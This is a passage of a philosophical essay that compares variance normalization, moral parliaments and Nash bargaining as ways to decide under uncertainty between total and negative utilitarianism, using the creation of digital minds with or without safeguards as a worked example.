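Someone who doubts that total and negative utilitarianism share a unit of value can still average them if she first rescales each view by the spread of the values it assigns. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) defends a version of this called variance normalization. Teachers use the same method when they compare a pupil's marks in two exams, one out of 20 and the other out of 500, by how many standard deviations each mark lies above or below the class average.

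### The formula, applied to full creation, no creation and safeguards

For each view, take the values it gives to a set of options, subtract their mean, and divide by their standard deviation. Then average the results by credence:

score of an option = sum over views of credence × (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Subtracting the mean only moves every option's score by the same amount, so it never affects the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation is what changes the balance between the views. (If a view values all the options equally, its standard deviation is zero, and one leaves its values alone, since it can't affect the choice.)

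Suppose the only options are full creation and no creation. On the total view, they are worth 0.99 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.495, so the normalized values are +1 and −1. On the negative view, they are worth −0.01 and 0, and the normalized values are −1 and +1. If *p* is the credence in the total view, full creation scores 2*p* − 1 and no creation scores 1 − 2*p*, so the view with more than half the credence determines the choice. Without rescaling, any credence above 1% in the total view was enough for full creation.

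The same thing happens with any two options on which two views disagree, because the size of the disagreement cancels out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks that a method without intertheoretic comparisons can hardly avoid this. If we can't tell on which view more is at stake, we know only that the views disagree and which one is more credible. But then the choice flips between trillions of minds and none at 50% credence, as it does for someone who simply follows the more credible view.

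Safeguarded creation is a middle option. Across the three options, the total view's values have a mean of about 0.647 and a standard deviation of about 0.458, while the negative view's have a mean of about −0.0034 and a standard deviation of about 0.0047.

| Option | Normalized value, total view | Normalized value, negative view |
|---|---|---|
| Full creation | 0.750 | −1.414 |
| No creation | −1.413 | 0.718 |
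| Safeguarded creation | 0.663 | 0.696 |

Moving from full to safeguarded creation lowers value by 0.09 on the total view and raises it by 2.11 on the negative view, so the method recommends full creation only if the credence in the total view is above 96%. Moving from no creation to safeguarded creation raises value by 2.08 on the total view and lowers it by 0.02 on the negative view, so the method recommends no creation only if that credence is below about 1%. At any credence in between, it recommends creating the minds with safeguards. The rescaling in effect multiplies the negative view's values by about 98 relative to the total view's.

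Equalizing variance also removes some of the puzzles about units. If a negative utilitarian multiplies all her figures by a thousand, her standard deviation grows a thousandfold and her normalized values stay the same. For the same reason, a version of the total view that we give only 0.001% credence can't win just because its values are a million times larger. And with a weak negative utilitarian, it no longer matters whether we match her units to a total utilitarian's on happiness or on suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian is harder to include, because the method requires ratios between differences in value, and she denies that any such ratio holds between happiness and suffering.

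### What an equal say means

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the idea that equally credible views should have equal influence on decisions. Matching the units of average and total utilitarianism in a world with one person would make nearly every practical decision about population follow the total view, while matching them in a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people would favour the average view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that favours neither, and they give two arguments that equalizing variance is that rule.

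The first argument is geometrical. A view that values all options equally has no influence on a choice, so we can measure a view's influence by how far it is from being indifferent. With two options, we can plot each view as a point, with its value for full creation on one axis and its value for no creation on the other. Indifferent views lie on the diagonal. The total view is about 0.70 from the diagonal and the negative view about 0.007. Giving them an equal say means rescaling them until these distances match. With any number of options, a view's distance from the nearest indifferent view is proportional to the standard deviation of the values it assigns, so equal distances mean equal variances.

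This argument for equalizing variance depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead add up the differences along each axis, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. If we count only the largest difference, it supports equalizing the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural choice because it treats all directions alike, but concede that the argument can't settle the matter alone.

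Their second argument comes from voting theory, where a person's voting power is the chance that her vote decides an election when we know nothing about how the others will vote. Suppose we know nothing about how someone divides her credence among moral views, and she then gives one view slightly more. The chance that this reverses her ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in value between them according to that view. If the ranking does reverse, the gain by that view's standard is the same difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and the average squared difference between pairs of options is twice the variance. So a little extra credence produces the same expected gain for each view, by that view's own standard, only if the variances are equal.

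One could instead count only the chance of being decisive and ignore the gain, which would mean equalizing the average absolute difference between options. The authors think the gain should count, because a utilitarian cares much more about getting her way over a million deaths than over a pinprick. They tentatively prefer variance because it follows from what they regard as the natural version of both arguments.

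One reply is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss this reply and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They still think we might want it to keep extreme views from dominating if theories can be compared, and that we need some principled scale if they can't. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the method only for theories that can't be compared.

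Whether equalizing variance is appropriate for digital minds therefore depends on whether total and strict negative utilitarians share a unit of value. If they agree about how bad suffering is, a total utilitarian could fairly complain that the method gives the negative view about a hundred times the weight it should have. If they have no common unit, the case for the method is much stronger.

### Why variance rather than range

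The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed range normalization, which treats the best available option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. In the three-option example, this gives almost the same result as equalizing variance. It multiplies the negative view's values by 99 instead of 98, and the thresholds stay at about 1% and 96%.

Matching ranges works much worse when one theory sorts nearly everything into two categories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist morality that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If we match the ranges over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian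 one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Variance normalization gives absolutism much less influence. Absolutism's options cluster at the two ends of its range, while most of utilitarianism's lie near the middle, so absolutism has a larger variance for its range and is scaled down relative to utilitarianism.

Other simple rules fail for a different reason. We could equalize the distance from the mean option to the best one, or from the mean to the worst. But these rules can give a theory and its exact reverse different weights, and it is hard to see why reversing a theory should change its influence. This matters for strict negative utilitarianism, which is lopsided because no option is better than zero and some are far below it.

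### Adding an option that everybody rejects

Adding mass misery, the fourth option in the running example, changes the result a great deal, although both views reject it.

| Option | Normalized value, total view | Normalized value, negative view |
|---|---|---|
| Full creation | 0.926 | 0.562 |
| No creation | −0.288 | 0.585 |
| Safeguarded creation | 0.876 | 0.585 |
| Mass misery | −1.514 | −1.732 |

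Adding mass misery as a fourth option raises the total view's standard deviation from 0.458 to 0.816, while the negative view's rises about 92-fold, from 0.0047 to 0.43. Next to a world of pure agony, the other three options all look nearly perfect to a negative utilitarian, and the normalized value she places on the safeguards falls from 2.11 to 0.023. The credence in the total view above which full creation beats safeguarded creation falls from about 96% to 32%, so someone with equal credence in the two views would now build the minds without safeguards. The effect would be larger if safeguards were not available, because adding mass misery to a choice between full creation and no creation lowers the threshold for full creation from 50% to less than 2%.

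The negative view still has equal variance, but almost all of that variance comes from its rating of mass misery, which neither side wants. Its objection to the suffering that remains under full creation therefore gets little weight, although that suffering is what the two sides disagree about.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) raises the same problem with a case about grants. Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals count morally, is choosing between cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and eradicating a local disease. He then receives a fourth application, to inject rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of learning something about migraine. This project is terrible if animals count and, on the paper's figures, worthless if they don't. Abdullah should obviously decide as if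 the application had never arrived. But if he has equal credence in both views and normalizes their figures by variance, its arrival changes his top choice from eradicating the disease to cash transfers.

Listing mass misery as an option is also odd, because hardly anyone would choose it on purpose. The realistic worry is that someone tries to create happy minds and ends up with miserable ones, and that risk belongs in the value of creating minds. A 1% chance that full creation turns into mass misery would roughly double its expected suffering, from 0.01 to 0.0199, and strengthen the negative utilitarian's case, whereas listing mass misery as a separate option weakens it.

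### Which options should set the scale

The rescaling can use a narrow set of options, those available in the decision at hand, or a broad set, those in every decision that one might face. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards the narrow set, mainly because people can use it. Someone deciding about digital minds can list her options, but she can't tell where safeguarded creation falls among everything that anyone could do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad set. To the objection that people can't use it, they reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which may differ from the procedure that people should follow in practice. Two of the method's three inventors co-wrote both works.

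One of their arguments is that any narrow method can lead to circular choices. Suppose someone divides her credence 40%, 30% and 30% among three theories that rank options A, B and C differently. The first ranks C above B and B above A, the second A above C and C above B, and the third B above A and A above C. In a choice between two options, a narrow method follows the majority of her credence. She chooses B over A with 70% of her credence in favor, C over B with 70%, and A over C with 60%. Total, weak negative and strict negative utilitarianism can't produce such a circle over full, safeguarded and no creation, because none of them ranks safeguarded creation last. But a narrow method still makes someone with 60% credence in the total view choose full creation when mass misery is among the options and safeguarded creation when it isn't. MacAskill and colleagues admit that narrow methods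 are inconsistent in this way, and aren't sure how serious the problem is.

A narrow method also depends on how we divide up the options, because splitting one into two that differ only trivially changes the variance. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give each option a weight, which is divided when the option is. This also allows a remote option to count for less. If mass misery has a weight of 1% and the other three options share the rest equally, the credence at which full creation overtakes safeguarded creation is about 55%. With a weight of 0.1%, it is about 78%. Range normalization doesn't use the weights and gives 33% in both cases, which is another reason to prefer variance. Gustafsson objects that weights don't help if a duplicate option is added to the list, since the original and its duplicate together weigh more than the original did. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato that the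 weights are ad hoc and have no independent justification.

With a broad set, we would average each view's variance over all the sets of options that a person might face, weighted by how likely she would have thought each set before learning anything about the world. This fixes one exchange rate between the views for every decision, so it no longer matters whether mass misery is on the list. It also lets a decision matter much more on one view than on another, which a narrow method can't do. But the rate depends heavily on what the other decisions are like. Suppose that 99% of them offer full, safeguarded and no creation, and the other 1% also offer mass misery. The threshold between full and safeguarded creation is then about 72% in all of them. If happiness and suffering instead varied equally and independently across all decisions, the total view would have twice the variance of the negative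 view, and the threshold would be about 26%.

Gustafsson points out that the variance over all possible options is undefined for some views without limits on value, such as total utilitarianism. Weighting options by their prior probability can solve this, but only if the chance of an option worth more than some amount falls faster than the square of that amount grows. Digital minds make this condition demanding. Measured in lives, a future with 10<sup>45</sup> of them adds 10<sup>90</sup> times its probability to the variance, so unless people give such futures an extremely small prior probability, those futures will determine the scale for both views. Gustafsson also asks why what a conscientious person does today should depend on the probabilities she started out with.

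Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a third possibility, which is to equalize variance only over the Pareto frontier, the options for which no alternative is better on one view without being worse on another. This excludes Abdullah's rat experiment and mass misery. Equalizing over the three remaining options gives the original thresholds of 1% and 96%. Full creation at half the scale would also be excluded, since safeguarded creation is better on both views.

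I think the frontier is the best of the three for a choice about digital minds, because it uses no influence on futures that both sides reject. But it doesn't make the result stable. Suppose engineers could also build minds with more intense joys and agonies, producing 1.5 units of happiness and 0.5 of suffering. This option is worth 1 on the total view, slightly more than full creation, so it is on the frontier. Only someone at least 99% sure of the total view would choose it, yet including it lowers the threshold between full and safeguarded creation from 96% to 33%, almost exactly as including mass misery did. We also can't apply the frontier to a set of every conceivable option, because there is always a larger and equally painless population, so nothing would be on the frontier.

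### Do the objections to equal say apply to moral views?

Shulman and Bostrom criticize equal-say methods as a way of comparing individuals' preferences. These methods do prevent anyone from gaining extra influence by having very strong preferences, which is one way a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. But Shulman and Bostrom object that the methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, that they ignore the feelings by which we usually judge how much people want something, and that they would give powerful parties with good alternatives the same weight as parties that have neither power nor good alternatives.

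The thermostat objection mostly disappears when we weigh moral views, because we can give a crude or silly theory a very low credence, whereas a method for comparing individuals gives everyone the same weight from the start. Simple minds don't gain influence either, because their happiness and suffering count through the values that total and negative utilitarians place on each option, and both can hold that a thermostat feels nothing.

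The second objection doesn't apply directly, because moral views have no feelings, but a similar one does. Equalizing variance ignores how much is at stake. If the negative view really implies that full creation is only slightly bad, then scaling up that badness to match the value the total view assigns to full creation is as misleading as treating a mild wish like a desperate one. This is the total utilitarian's complaint again, and it is as strong as the case for a shared unit.

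The objection about power matters a great deal if the two sides are real groups who control the resources, though not if one undecided person is weighing the two views. Suppose total utilitarians could build most of the minds without anyone's consent, while negative utilitarians couldn't stop anyone. Equalizing the variance of their values would ignore this, so the total utilitarians would have little reason to accept the result.

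## A parliament of moral views

A person who can't put two moral views on one scale might instead imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what she should do. Each delegate judges the options only by their own view, so nobody has to decide how a unit of value under negative utilitarianism compares with one under total utilitarianism.

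The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and worked on it with Toby Ord. In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) presented it as "a kind of metaphor" that they didn't think was exactly right. His example was a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own interests. Her parliament would mostly let her live selfishly. But the few utilitarian delegates could give way on most questions in return for getting their way on the one they care about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks. Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller account in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

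### How the delegates negotiate and vote

In a parliament of 100 delegates, someone with 70% credence in the total view and 30% in the negative view would have 70 delegates for the first and 30 for the second. The delegates negotiate before voting. They may trade votes on one question for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Then each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

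Under ordinary majority rule, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Even a large majority gains by offering a small minority something in return for its votes under proportional chances voting, because each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of being chosen.

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord adopt a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they believe in the lottery.

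In Newberry and Ord's main example, a woman called Kira is choosing her dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and want linguine with clams. Another 20 follow a rule against pork and accept either the linguine or lentil curry, while the last 10 count the welfare of all animals and accept only the curry. Kira would choose the pork pie if she followed the most credible view, and the linguine if she chose the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is their judgment of how the bargaining would go, since the example doesn't quantify how much each group cares.

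### Fifty delegates on each side

In the running example, someone has equal credence in the total view and the strict negative view, and can choose full, safeguarded or no creation. If her delegates can't agree, 50 vote for full creation and 50 for no creation, which gives each option a 50% chance. This lottery is worth 0.495 on the total view and −0.005 on the negative view. Safeguarded creation is worth 0.9499 and −0.0001, so both sides do better by voting for it together. The total delegates give up about 4% of the value of full creation, but remove the 50% chance that no minds are created. The negative delegates accept a little suffering for certain, but avoid a 50% chance of a hundred times as much.

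Each side could hold out for a better deal, for example by keeping some of its votes on its favorite option. But with 50 delegates each, any deal that cannot be improved for both sides at once gives safeguarded creation at least 51 votes, so it wins.

If nobody makes threats, adding mass misery to the list of options changes nothing, because no delegate wants to vote for it. Under variance normalization, the same addition made a person with equal credences give up the safeguards.

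### Ninety delegates against ten

With 90 total and 10 negative delegates, the total delegates would win any ordinary vote. But if they expect a lottery, 10 opposing votes give them a 10% chance of losing 0.99, an expected loss of 0.099. With safeguards they lose only 0.0401, so they would rather have everyone vote for safeguarded creation than have no deal. The same is true whenever there are at least five negative delegates.

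The total delegates can get even more by offering less. Suppose the 10 negative delegates move their votes from no creation to safeguarded creation, and in return a single total delegate also votes for it. Expected suffering falls slightly, so the negative delegates gain, but nearly all the benefit goes to the total delegates.

| Delegates (total–negative) | Votes | Expected value, total view | Expected value, negative view | Option with most votes |
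|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 full, 50 none | 0.495 | −0.0050 | Tie |
| 50–50 | 100 safeguarded | 0.9499 | −0.0001 | Safeguarded |
| 90–10 | 90 full, 10 none | 0.891 | −0.0090 | Full |
| 90–10 | 100 safeguarded | 0.9499 | −0.0001 | Safeguarded |
| 90–10 | 89 full, 11 safeguarded | 0.9856 | −0.0089 | Full |

In the last row, the negative delegates believe that a lottery will decide the vote and that their deal has secured an 11% chance of safeguards. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so they get nothing and full creation goes ahead. Whether a person with 90% credence in the total view should build the safeguards therefore depends on how well imaginary delegates bargain, and Newberry and Ord give no rule for that. The problem arises once the total view has 52 delegates. A real lottery would honor the deal but leave trillions of lives to chance.

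### When no compromise is available

If the only options are full creation and no creation, the delegates have nothing to trade within this decision. Any change in the odds that helps one side hurts the other, so everyone votes for their favorite and the larger side wins. The outcome flips at 50% credence, as it did under variance normalization. In her lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves replaces the vote with a formula from bargaining theory and finds that the stakes still make no difference. Under that formula, a person who is 90% sure that eating meat is slightly better than abstaining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong, should eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong might be.

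*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a sharper version of the objection. If one theory implies that option A is vastly worse than B, a slightly more probable theory implies that A is slightly better, and no other decision is pending, a parliament chooses A. One participant suggested adding dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that delegates had something to trade. Newberry and Ord claim only that their parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, because delegates can save their bargaining power for the decisions they care about most.

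Creating half as many minds would not help the two sides agree, because it would be worth 0.495 on the total view and −0.005 on the negative view, the same as a coin toss between creating all of them and creating none. In the running example, delegates have something to negotiate about only if an option cuts suffering by a larger proportion than it cuts happiness. The parliament therefore gives a strong reason to look for safeguards, but no reason to settle on a medium-sized population.

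Newberry and Ord count it as an advantage that a parliament can choose a compromise that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would never select. Suppose each side's favorite option is barely tolerable to the other, and a third option gives both sides 45% of what they want. One of the extremes has a higher expected choiceworthiness than the third option, whatever the credences and the exchange rate. But under proportional chances voting, delegates who judge lotteries by their average value would not all vote for the third option either. If each side has 50 delegates, a lottery between the extremes gives both sides 50% on average, and at any other split one side gets more than that. So under this voting rule, the parliament has the advantage only if the delegates dislike gambling for its own sake.

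### Indifferent and uncompromising delegates

If engineers could make happy minds that never suffered, lexical negative delegates would vote to create them. Strict negative delegates would have no reason to vote for or against, and Newberry and Ord don't say how such delegates should vote. If they abstain or vote at random, the total delegates get their way, which seems right, because creating the minds is better on the total view and no worse on the strict negative view.

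But indifferent delegates could also trade their votes. Fifty of them could threaten to vote for no creation unless the total delegates supported, say, more spending on relieving existing pain. If they carried out the threat, they would lose nothing, but the total delegates would lose half a unit of expected value. Indifference causes a bigger problem in Greaves's bargaining version. The formula multiplies all the theories' gains together, so a theory on which all outcomes are equally good makes every product zero, because its own gain is always zero. Greaves notes that the method then falls "near-silent" even if the person has only a tiny credence in that theory.

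Lexical delegates who want as little expected suffering as possible will accept safeguarded creation on the same terms as strict negative delegates. Those who refuse to take part in any plan that is certain to cause suffering of a kind they think nothing can outweigh will vote for no creation, whatever other delegates offer. Even with good safeguards, a population of trillions would almost certainly include some such suffering, whereas without a deal there is at least some chance that no minds are created and nobody suffers.

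Suppose there are 50 delegates for total utilitarianism, 40 for strict negative utilitarianism and 10 who refuse to compromise. The first two groups can agree on safeguarded creation, which wins with 90 votes. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the uncompromising view could have blocked this option, but in the parliament it has only 10 votes. Newberry and Ord regard this resistance to fanaticism as one of the parliament's main strengths.

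If all the negative delegates refuse to compromise because they won't accept any suffering, the majority decides the outcome. With 51 negative delegates, the parliament votes to create no minds. With only 49, the total delegates have no one to make a deal with and vote for full creation, which leads to much more suffering than a compromise would have.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Newberry and Ord admit that their method can produce circular choices, as narrow forms of variance normalization can. In the running example, this requires a view that ranks safeguarded creation last. Such a view might hold that it is wrong to create minds to order, and worse to engineer them so that they cannot suffer. Its delegates prefer no creation to full creation, and full to safeguarded. Suppose they hold a third of the seats, total delegates hold another third, and the rest belong to weak negative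 utilitarians, who weigh suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness. The weak negative delegates prefer safeguarded creation to no creation, and no creation to full creation.

Two thirds of the delegates then prefer full creation to safeguarded creation, two thirds prefer safeguarded creation to no creation, and two thirds prefer no creation to full creation. If the parliament meets separately for each pair of options, every option loses to one of the others. Delegates also have nothing to negotiate over when there are only two options, so bargaining can't end the cycle.

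Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a "major theoretical defect", but, based on Beckstead's argument, they think it is almost unavoidable for any method that resists fanaticism. Having the parliament consider more decisions at once reduces the problem but makes its verdict harder to work out.

### Rules that nobody has written

Greaves objects that the method is underspecified because its inventors fixed neither the bargaining procedure nor the voting rule, as Bostrom had acknowledged. Newberry and Ord reply that the parliament is a family of methods and that theirs is one promising version. For example, following the most credible view is equivalent to a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is equivalent to one in which each delegate honestly scores every option and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord concede that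 finding the best set of rules may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government, but they regard this as a challenge, not a refutation.

The most serious gap in the rules is that they don't prevent threats. Suppose each side has 50 delegates, and one total delegate threatens to vote for mass misery unless all the negative delegates vote for full creation. On the negative view, a 1% chance of mass misery is as bad as full creation for certain. If the negative delegates refuse, the expected value on their view is −0.0149, but if they give in it is −0.01. Carrying out the threat would lower the expected value on the total view by only about 0.02. So a single delegate could secure full creation by threatening to vote for an option that both sides reject.

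Bostrom said that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had no full account of what counts as blackmail. Refusing to vote for a compromise is ordinary bargaining, and voting for mass misery out of spite is obviously a threat, but a delegate who doesn't care about the outcome and asks for a favor in return for her vote is somewhere in between. Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested replacing clever delegates with a fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also replace the debate and the vote with a formula, which makes the results calculable but the parliament much harder to imagine.

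### Parliaments with numbers

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a parliament in which language models represent deontology (an ethics of duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models propose answers to a moral question, revise each other's proposals, and score the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins, so the final step maximizes expected choiceworthiness with capped scores. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, and reported an error measure 57.3% lower than that of a single model asked for one score. The parliament's models had worked examples in the prompt and the single model had none, so the examples may explain some of the improvement. The design has one delegate for all of utilitarianism, so it cannot represent a dispute between total and negative utilitarians.

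Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* comes closer. It lets users fill a parliament with delegates who hold different worldviews and divide a budget between 19 hypothetical charitable projects. A worldview's settings include how much it values future people, and whether it values creating good things as well as preventing bad ones. To represent the effective altruism community, Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey and gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians, a quarter of whom were negative utilitarians. With the same delegates, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI risk under expected choiceworthiness, entirely to shrimp welfare under ranked-choice voting, and to a wide range of projects under approval voting and bargaining.

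Rethink Priorities did not use the parliament to study how many people or digital minds to create. The closest result concerns a fund that raises awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The fund's value depends partly on how good the future would be. When the team made the fund's assumed benefits ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and bargaining favored it, but approval voting did not. In another test, raising an arts charity's assumed benefits could make it the best project on every worldview except negative utilitarianism.

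Under approval voting, as described in Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, delegates vote for every option that gives them at least 80% of the value of their favorite. In the running example, we can score each option on a scale from a view's worst option to its best. Safeguarded creation then scores 96% on the total view and 99% on the negative view, so every delegate approves of it, while full creation and no creation each get approval from only one side. Safeguarded creation therefore wins however the seats are divided, even 99 to 1. But if we add mass misery to the list of options, full creation also scores 99% on the negative view. Every delegate then approves of both full and safeguarded creation, so they tie.

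## Nash bargaining between moral views

Newberry and Ord's parliament does not specify what deal its delegates would reach. Economists have a standard formula for that, the Nash bargaining solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply to moral uncertainty. In their model, one imaginary player represents each moral view and judges every option by that view alone.

The formula starts from the disagreement point, which is the outcome we assume if the players reach no agreement. A player's gain from an option is the difference between its value on her view and the value of the disagreement point on the same view. If *p* is the credence in the total view, the rule is to choose the option with the largest value of

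(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1 − *p*</sup>,

where *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the option's values on the total and negative views, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the values of the disagreement point. An option is eligible only if neither player does worse under it than at the disagreement point, since she would otherwise refuse. Mixtures of options count as options too. In the running example, where value is linear in resources, a mixture can be a lottery or a division of the resources.

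Multiplying the gains favors deals that share them evenly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal that gives two players gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the even deal wins. Using each view's credence as the exponent on its gain tilts the result towards the more credible view. If the player who gains 6 has 90% of the credence, the uneven deal scores about 5.4 and the even one 4.

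Nash showed in 1950 that his rule, with equal exponents, is the only one that meets four conditions. Rescaling a player's values must not change the result. No available alternative may be better for one player and no worse for the others. Players in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the players would not have agreed on must not change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the version with unequal exponents because credences usually differ.

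The method needs no common scale because of the first condition. If a negative utilitarian multiplies all her figures by 1,000, every gain on her view becomes 1,000 times larger. With equal credence in the two views, every product becomes about 32 times larger, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding a constant to all her figures has no effect either, because it cancels when we subtract the disagreement point.

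Splitting a view into identical copies also changes nothing. Someone who divides 60% credence equally among three copies of strict negative utilitarianism gets the same answer as someone who counts it once, because *x*<sup>0.2</sup> × *x*<sup>0.2</sup> × *x*<sup>0.2</sup> = *x*<sup>0.6</sup>. If she instead followed the most credible view, the split would make her switch to the total view, at 40%. Versions of a view that differ only in scale count as copies too, so it doesn't matter how she spreads her credence between ordinary and "amplified" total utilitarianism. The strict and threshold forms of negative utilitarianism are different theories, however, and the lexical form doesn't fit the model, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every view's values can be represented by ordinary numbers and that every view ranks gambles by their expected value.

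### Creating some of the minds

When there are only two options and the views disagree about which is better, the Nash bargaining rule selects a mixture that gives each option a weight equal to the credence in the view that prefers it, provided the disagreement point combines the worst available value on each view (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Proposition 1).

If the options are full creation and no creation, the worst values are 0 on the total view and −0.01 on the negative view. If a share *s* of the resources goes into creating minds, the total player gains 0.99*s* over its worst value and the negative player gains 0.01 × (1 − *s*). The constants don't affect the ranking, so the rule maximizes *s*<sup>*p*</sup> × (1 − *s*)<sup>1 − *p*</sup>, where *p* is the credence in the total view. This is largest when *s* = *p*. A person with 70% credence in the total view should therefore create 70%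 of the possible population, or 68% if her credence falls to 68%. Under variance normalization and under Newberry and Ord's parliament, the same small change could take her from trillions of minds to none.

Safeguards remove most of the need to split. The disagreement point is still (0, −0.01), with the total view's value first. Safeguarded creation gives the total player a gain of 0.9499 out of a possible 0.99, or 96%, and the negative player a gain of 0.0099 out of a possible 0.01, or 99%. With this disagreement point, a single compromise beats every mixture as long as the credence in each view is smaller than the share of that view's possible gain that the compromise delivers. Safeguarded creation therefore wins when the credence in the total view is between about 1% and 96%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a more even case, in which a compromise delivers 70% of what each side wants and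 wins at any credence between 30% and 70%.

Outside that range, the rule again mixes options. Someone with 98% credence in the total view would build about half the population without safeguards. With 0.5% credence, she would put half the resources into safeguarded minds and leave the rest unused.

These are the same thresholds that variance normalization produced for the three options. In both cases they depend on which outcomes we use to measure the views, which are the list of options for variance normalization and the disagreement point for Nash bargaining.

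### What happens if the players don't agree

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point. It could combine each view's worst value among all the options, or only among those on the Pareto frontier. It could be a lottery in which each view's favorite option has a chance equal to the view's credence. Or it could come from outside the model, such as what happens if the person does nothing. Almost every candidate leads to a different answer in the running example.

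| If the players fail to agree | Value on the total view | Value on the negative view | Result at even credences | Credence in the total view at which safeguarded creation wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No creation | 0 | 0 | No creation | Never |
| Full creation | 0.99 | −0.01 | Full creation | Never |
| Worst values on the frontier | 0 | −0.01 | Safeguarded creation | 1% to 96% |
| Credence-weighted lottery | 0.495 | −0.005 | Safeguarded creation | 9.5% to 81% |
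| Worst values, including mass misery | −1 | −1 | Full creation | 0.02% to 32% |

(The lottery's values are for even credences and change with them.)

If the disagreement point is no creation, safeguarded creation would give the total player a gain of 0.9499 but leave the negative player 0.0001 worse off. The negative player would therefore reject it, along with any other plan that produces minds with some suffering. No creation is then the only eligible option, so the Nash product plays no role. This holds even if the person has only 0.001% credence in the negative view.

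But the result would reverse if the safeguarded project also relieved just 0.0002 units of existing suffering. The negative player would then gain 0.0001 from it, and the total player 0.9501. Safeguarded creation would win at any credence in the total view below 99.9%, even one close to zero.

When **full creation** is the disagreement point, no option on the list is better on the total view, so the total player can't gain from any deal. She rejects adding the safeguards because it would lower her payoff by 0.0401. She now holds the veto, even if credence in the total view is only 0.001%.

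**The worst values on the frontier.** Setting the disagreement point at each view's worst value on the frontier gives (0, −0.01), as in the last calculation. At even credences, safeguarded creation scores the square root of 0.9499 × 0.0099, which is 0.097. Building half the population without safeguards scores 0.050. Full creation and no creation each score zero, because each leaves one view with no gain.

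**The credence-weighted lottery.** At even credences, the players expect payoffs of 0.495 and −0.005 if they fail to agree, as the delegates in the parliament did. Safeguarded creation gives them gains of 0.4549 and 0.0049 over the lottery. Full creation and no creation are ineligible because each leaves one player worse off than the lottery. Safeguarded creation therefore wins, but over a narrower range of credences than before. At 90% credence in the total view, the rule puts about two thirds of the resources into minds without safeguards.

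**Mass misery.** The gains to the total and negative players are now 1.99 and 0.99 from full creation, 1.9499 and 0.9999 from safeguarded creation, and 1 and 1 from no creation. At even credences, the products are 1.404, 1.396 and 1, so full creation narrowly wins. It gives the total player about 2% more than safeguarded creation does and the negative player about 1% less, so it wins whenever credence in the total view is above roughly one third.

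Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that an option that is worse than another on every view should not affect the choice. They therefore recommend using each view's worst value among the options on the frontier, rather than among all the options. With this change, mass misery no longer affects the choice, and bargaining again selects the safeguards.

### Whether moral views have a disagreement point

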